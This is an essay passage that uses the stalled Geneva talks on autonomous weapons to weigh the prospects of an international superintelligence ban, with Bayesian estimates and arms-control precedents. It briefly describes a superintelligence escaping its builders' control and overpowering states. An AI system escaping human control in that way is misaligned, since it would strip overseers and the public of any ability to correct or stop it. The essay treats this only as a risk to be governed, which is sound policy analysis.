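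### Whether the ban is still preemptive

A ban on superintelligence alone would still be preemptive, since nobody has built it. But the proposed rules also cover earlier stages of development, and companies have begun some of the work the rules would stop, such as the automated AI research that the British bill would make a crime. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. More concretely, Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May.

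Independent evidence is more modest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Lawyers could therefore argue about whether any company has yet crossed the bill's line, much as they could about the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

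In both cases, the technology becomes harder to give up as its use spreads. Engineers get used to working with AI agents, companies sell the agents to others, and a company that returned to slower methods would fall behind its competitors. A halt on automated AI research would have disrupted the industry very little in 2023. By late 2026 it would change how the leading companies work every day, and each further year will make it more disruptive.

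States that miss the chance to prevent autonomous weapons can still limit them afterwards, as they did with landmines. But if supporters of a superintelligence ban are right about loss of control, nobody would be in a position to negotiate a later treaty. Slow diplomacy is therefore a worse obstacle for a superintelligence ban than it was for the weapons treaty, unless the slower forecasts are correct. If Clark's estimate is closer, governments would have to move about as fast as they did in 1963 and give up much more.

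## How much one stalled campaign says about another ban

People who agree about everything that happened in Geneva can still draw opposite conclusions about superintelligence. Some may think the talks showed that powerful governments will not accept binding limits on any kind of AI, while others may think they showed only how much armies want drones.

### Three readings of the stall

Fabio Lauria, who runs the AI company Electe, is the most pessimistic. In Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything* (2026), written seven months before the November conference, he predicted that the treaty would fail and called the reason for its failure "the best predictor" of how global AI regulation will go over the next decade. He sees the same pattern in civilian AI, where the strongest powers resist any limit that could take away their lead, international bodies issue principles they cannot enforce,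 and governments use narrower measures, such as limits on chip exports to China, in place of a common rule. He expects binding obligations only within the borders of governments willing to enforce them.

Lauria was right about November but less right about the cause. He blamed the lack of a shared definition, yet the stall continued after September's agreement on a description. That fits better with his other explanation, that a single country can block everything.

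Lauria does not mention superintelligence, and nobody seems to have published the same prediction about a superintelligence ban. The nearest equivalent comes from people who want the United States to build superintelligence first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that these advocates consider a race inevitable and attempts at cooperation possibly naive. But they base their argument on the military advantage that superintelligence would bring, not on the weapons talks.

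Katzke and Futerman think the two cases are different in kind. They start from the advocates' assumption that the first state with superintelligence could overpower every other state. A rival that believed this, they argue, would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its builder if it escaped control. Even an obedient system would give the few people who commanded it enough power to end democracy at home. A race to build superintelligence would therefore endanger the state that ran it, unlike a race to build drones. Lord Browne, writing for RUSI, reaches much the same conclusion.

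Katzke and Futerman agree with Lauria about AI in general. They think arms control for it is "unlikely to succeed", and would leave military drones to separate agreements. They rely on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms treaties work best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not built into a state's army and economy. Autonomous drones meet neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be distinguishable from ordinary AI work and to remain separate from the economy until someone completes it.

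This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. The largest training runs also produce the models that companies sell, and the leading companies use those models in their own research. Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments understand the danger and put survival first, but one of their examples shows that even such a government might build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds it and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States also thinks a Chinese project would be equally disastrous whether or not China kept control, it would build, because building carries the lower risk of disaster.

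They think trust can solve this problem. In their model, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will too, so inspections could be far from perfect. But that low threshold depends on the payoff of 0 for holding back alone. If that payoff were −100, a state would need to be about 93% sure.

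Before the campaign had fully stalled, the Future of Life Institute published *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, which calls the governance of autonomous weapons "a dry-run, and precedent" for governing artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The institute argued that both involve races, governments, secrecy and machines that people may be unable to control. In both, the danger comes from incompetence in early versions and from competence in later ones. The institute doubted that states could quickly invent the methods and institutions to govern such AI. It also doubted that bodies like the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would supply them, since those bodies leave out military questions to make agreement easier.

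On this reading, supporters of a superintelligence ban can learn from the failure, for example by avoiding a forum in which any state has a veto. But the post also called the weapons "the easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to coordinate, because the public disliked them and no strong interest group wanted them. If states have failed at the easiest case, they look less likely to succeed at a harder one. The institute, which now campaigns for a superintelligence ban, could reply that the case has since become harder, because drone makers and the Pentagon are now strong interest groups that want the weapons.

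### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows where these readings differ. Suppose that, before considering the weapons talks, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a superintelligence ban is achievable, meaning that the United States and China would both join one and keep to it.

Suppose a ban on superintelligence is achievable in 20 of 100 possible worlds. Suppose also that the autonomous weapons talks stall in 60% of the worlds where the ban is achievable, which makes 12, and in 90% of the others, which makes 72. The talks have stalled, so the real world is one of these 84. The ban is achievable in 12 of them, so the chance that it is achievable falls from 20% to about 14%.

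The table repeats the calculation with two other values for the first assumption. The last column shows what the same person should have concluded if states had agreed on a weapons treaty.

| Chance of a stall if a superintelligence ban is achievable | Chance of a stall if it is not | Chance of a ban after the stall | Chance of a ban if the weapons talks had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 19% | 27% |
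| 60% | 90% | 14% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 3% | 69% |

Someone who thinks the two cases have little in common, as Katzke and Futerman do, should choose a figure near 85% and hardly change their mind. The 10% figure suits someone who thinks that governments capable of banning superintelligence would almost certainly have managed to limit drones first. Lauria's claim that the same mechanism blocks both bans supports a figure closer to 10%, as does the Future of Life Institute's claim about the easiest opportunity, if taken literally.

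In every row, a weapons treaty would have changed the estimate more than the stall does. The stall is weak evidence because it was likely in most of the worlds, whereas a treaty would have been a surprise. The institute therefore had good reason to want a treaty as a precedent.

The new estimate depends only on the starting estimate and the ratio between the two stall probabilities. If the talks were certain to stall whether or not a superintelligence ban was achievable, the estimate would stay at 20%. If the probability of a stall was 60% with an achievable ban and 90% without one, someone who began at 50% would end at 40%, and someone who began at 5% would end at about 3%. A person who chose 20% because arms control usually fails has already counted part of the evidence and should not count it again in full.

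### Causes the two failures might share

Russia's refusal was enough to prevent negotiations in November. Even if Washington and Beijing had been ready to ban superintelligence, Russia would probably still have refused to limit its drones during a war, and the talks in Geneva would still have stalled. So 85% is a better guess than 10% for the chance of a stall in that case, and the absence of a treaty on autonomous weapons is weak evidence about the prospects for banning superintelligence.

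The American position is stronger evidence, because a superintelligence ban needs American consent. Suppose such a ban has a 20% chance of being achievable, and the United States was 50% likely to oppose binding rules on drones if it is achievable and 90% likely if it isn't. American opposition to the drone rules then lowers the chance that a ban is achievable from 20% to 12%. But an American government that feared losing control of superintelligence could still want drones that obey its orders. If opposition to the drone rules was therefore 80% likely even when a ban is achievable, the chance falls only to 18%.

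Both failures may have a broader cause. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The United States and Russia abandoned their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. The university does not conclude that verification is impossible. But if the great powers now distrust each other too much to accept new inspections, that would hinder a superintelligence ban more than a drone treaty, which states could have signed without inspectors.

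Someone who takes this decline seriously should probably start below 20%. They should then give the weapons stall less weight, because it results from a decline they have already counted.

The calculation also uses the stall only as evidence about governments, but the stall may affect what they do next. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) finds that successful agreements often build on earlier ones, and that the 1997 ban on landmines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible. A treaty on autonomous weapons might have given diplomats tested wording and some experience of limiting AI together. Negotiators on superintelligence will have to start without such a treaty.

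### Six causes in one case

Accounts of the weapons talks give six causes for the stall, from military interest to slow diplomacy. If each could be present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations. The talks are an example of only one, in which every cause was present to some degree, so they cannot show what would have happened if one were missing.

People who followed the talks closely have not separated the causes either. After the meetings of 2021 and 2022, Human Rights Watch blamed the lack of a common purpose, the consensus rule and the absence of deadlines. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, lists unclear definitions, civilian uses of the same software, rivalry between states and the difficulty of verification, and calls them "interlocking".

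The causes also interact. A consensus rule does little harm to a campaign if no government badly wants the weapon, as with blinding lasers in 1995, but a great deal if even one does. The stall therefore can't be split into a share due to the rule and a share due to military interest.

Scharre and Lamberth compared many attempts to control weapons, from ancient rules against poison to the ban on cluster munitions, including attempts that failed. They found that success depends partly on whether states want control, which states decide by weighing a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor in that decision. Success also depends on whether control is practical, which requires a clear line, a rule armies can follow, some way to see whether others comply, and preferably few states whose agreement is essential.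 Complete bans have mostly lasted, while rules that allowed submarines or bombers to attack some targets but not others collapsed in wartime.

They found that an agreement's legal status has had almost no effect on whether states keep to it, and that the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from pursuing anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any formal agreement. So states could be showing restraint on autonomous weapons even though the Geneva talks have produced no binding treaty, and a similar failure over superintelligence would not by itself prove that states had begun to race.

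They also found that fear of retaliation, more than law, keeps armies to the rules in wartime. Hitler held back from bombing British cities early in the Second World War because he expected Britain to reply in kind. A state that used superintelligence to dominate all the others would not have to fear retaliation. Its rivals could restrain it only beforehand, by threatening to sabotage the project or to build their own superintelligence.

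Scharre and Lamberth's criteria are of limited use for forecasting. The two drew up the list from cases whose outcomes they already knew, so it probably fits the past better than it will fit the future. Their subject is military AI, and they think states could limit particular uses of it but not ban it altogether. They acknowledge that restraint between states is the exception but do not estimate how rare it is, so the 20% in the worked example has no firm basis.

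### Failures that were not final

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, asking states to hand all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several treat the plan as a warning. One study concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after both superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb.

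In 1948, international control of nuclear weapons looked hopeless. That judgment was right about the Baruch Plan, but 20 years later states agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a much weaker agreement that let five countries keep their weapons. Autonomous weapons may follow the same course, with a narrow protocol in place of the ban that campaigners first wanted. But a similar compromise on superintelligence, which let a few developers build it, would not satisfy anyone who thinks a single developer could cause a disaster.

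Poison gas took longer, with 68 years between the ban on its use and a ban on possession that came with an international organisation to inspect. These examples are encouraging partly because people remember long negotiations that ended in a treaty better than those that didn't. The Conference on Disarmament, another consensus forum, agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons, but there is still no treaty.

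Timing matters as well as patience. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the atomic bomb was so shocking that governments took radical proposals seriously between 1944 and 1951, and then the opportunity passed. A ban that looks impossible in 2026 might briefly become possible after a disaster. The Geneva talks provide no evidence of how governments would behave then, because autonomous weapons have not yet caused a comparable shock.

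### Choosing the precedent

Lauria uses the autonomous weapons talks as a precedent, while campaigners prefer the ban on blinding lasers and arms controllers often prefer nuclear treaties. The choice of precedent affects the conclusion. Fujimoto and Benz say they chose nuclear arms control because the stakes are comparable, rival superpowers managed to verify each other's conduct, and AI researchers already understand the basic ideas. They leave out other comparisons, such as chemical weapons, because these would "fragment" the argument. That is reasonable in a short paper meant to persuade, but a case chosen partly because rivals cooperated cannot show how often rivals cooperate.

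The choice of analogy can affect policy too. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a weapon, an alien and a new form of electricity. He describes a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on remedies like those used in public health. Most people in both groups still favoured policing. Maas argues that an analogy cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. But predictions based on an analogy can be wrong.

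Maas also thinks that people underestimate how often states hold back. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he points out that the public remembers failures of arms control better than technologies that nobody built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. In a longer survey, Maas has counted about 160 candidate cases of restraint, though many need further study.

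Looking only at Geneva would miss all of these cases, but they give less reason for optimism about banning superintelligence than their number suggests. Governments dropped some of the projects because of cost or doubts that they would work, and many of the decisions involved no agreement with a rival. Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and earned nothing in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions weak or absent in AI. For example, developers sell each generation of models while they work on the next.

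In reply to critics who say nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare, Hatz argues that many comparisons don't depend on similarity. People can take concepts from history, use it to make bold proposals respectable, and learn what will not work, all without treating it as a forecast. Hatz also reports the objection that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can know how it would have gone under other policies. This weakens predictions more than warnings. Negotiators can learn from the Geneva talks that states may spend three years on a draft without deciding whether it will bind anyone, which is useful to know even if superintelligence has little in common with drones.

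This version of the rehearsal argument is the easiest to defend, but it helps only if the people who negotiate on superintelligence know what went wrong in Geneva. The Future of Life Institute has worked on both campaigns, but Britain's choice of the G20 for its compact on AI suggests that governments may not have learned the lesson about vetoes there.

### What could change the estimate by 2028

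By the time the expert group's mandate ends in 2028, there should be better evidence about how the United States and China deal with advanced AI. The table starts from the 14% in the worked example. The probabilities in the table are guesses, and each row shows the effect of one outcome alone.

| Outcome by the end of 2028 | Chance if a superintelligence ban is achievable | Chance if it is not | New estimate |
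|---|---|---|---|
| The parties to the CCW again postpone deciding whether the weapons rules will be binding | 60% | 75% | 12% |
| A hundred or so states agree on a weapons treaty without the United States and Russia | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| The United States accepts a binding protocol that prohibits some autonomous weapons | 15% | 3% | 45% |
| The United States and China let each other check a limit on AI training | 30% | 2% | 71% |
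| A serious AI disaster leads to nothing more than voluntary measures | 5% | 20% | 4% |

Most people already expect another postponement in Geneva, so one should barely change estimates of how likely a superintelligence ban is. A treaty among willing states would be almost no evidence either way, because the states that matter most to a superintelligence ban would not have joined. If Russia alone blocked a binding protocol that the United States and China were both ready to accept, those estimates should rise, even though the result would look like another failure.

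Events outside Geneva would change this assessment most. If Washington and Beijing allowed even a modest check on each other's training runs, such as inspectors at one data centre on each side, they would show that they could accept something the Geneva talks never seriously covered. Using the incident channel they announced in September 2026 would be weaker evidence, since a government gives up little by sending a warning. The evidence would be somewhat stronger if one government used the channel to report a failure of its own that the other had not discovered.

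Leaders' beliefs about the danger also matter, but speeches are poor evidence of those beliefs. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher, Finke notes. Finke argues that such strong beliefs led states to accept international nuclear inspections they might otherwise have found too expensive or too intrusive. A comparable sign today would be a government stopping one of its own leading projects, or paying its companies to stop, before its rival had agreed to do the same.

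Weak measures after an AI disaster would be the worst sign for a ban on superintelligence, because governments have sometimes acted quickly after a scare. The incidents of 2026 do not yet test this, since people contained them and few governments treated them as disasters.

President Trump's term runs until January 2029, and his government has already refused twice in the General Assembly, so another American refusal in 2028 would add little evidence. If Trump changed policy after promising to encourage superintelligence, that would be much stronger evidence than the same change by a successor who had campaigned for it.
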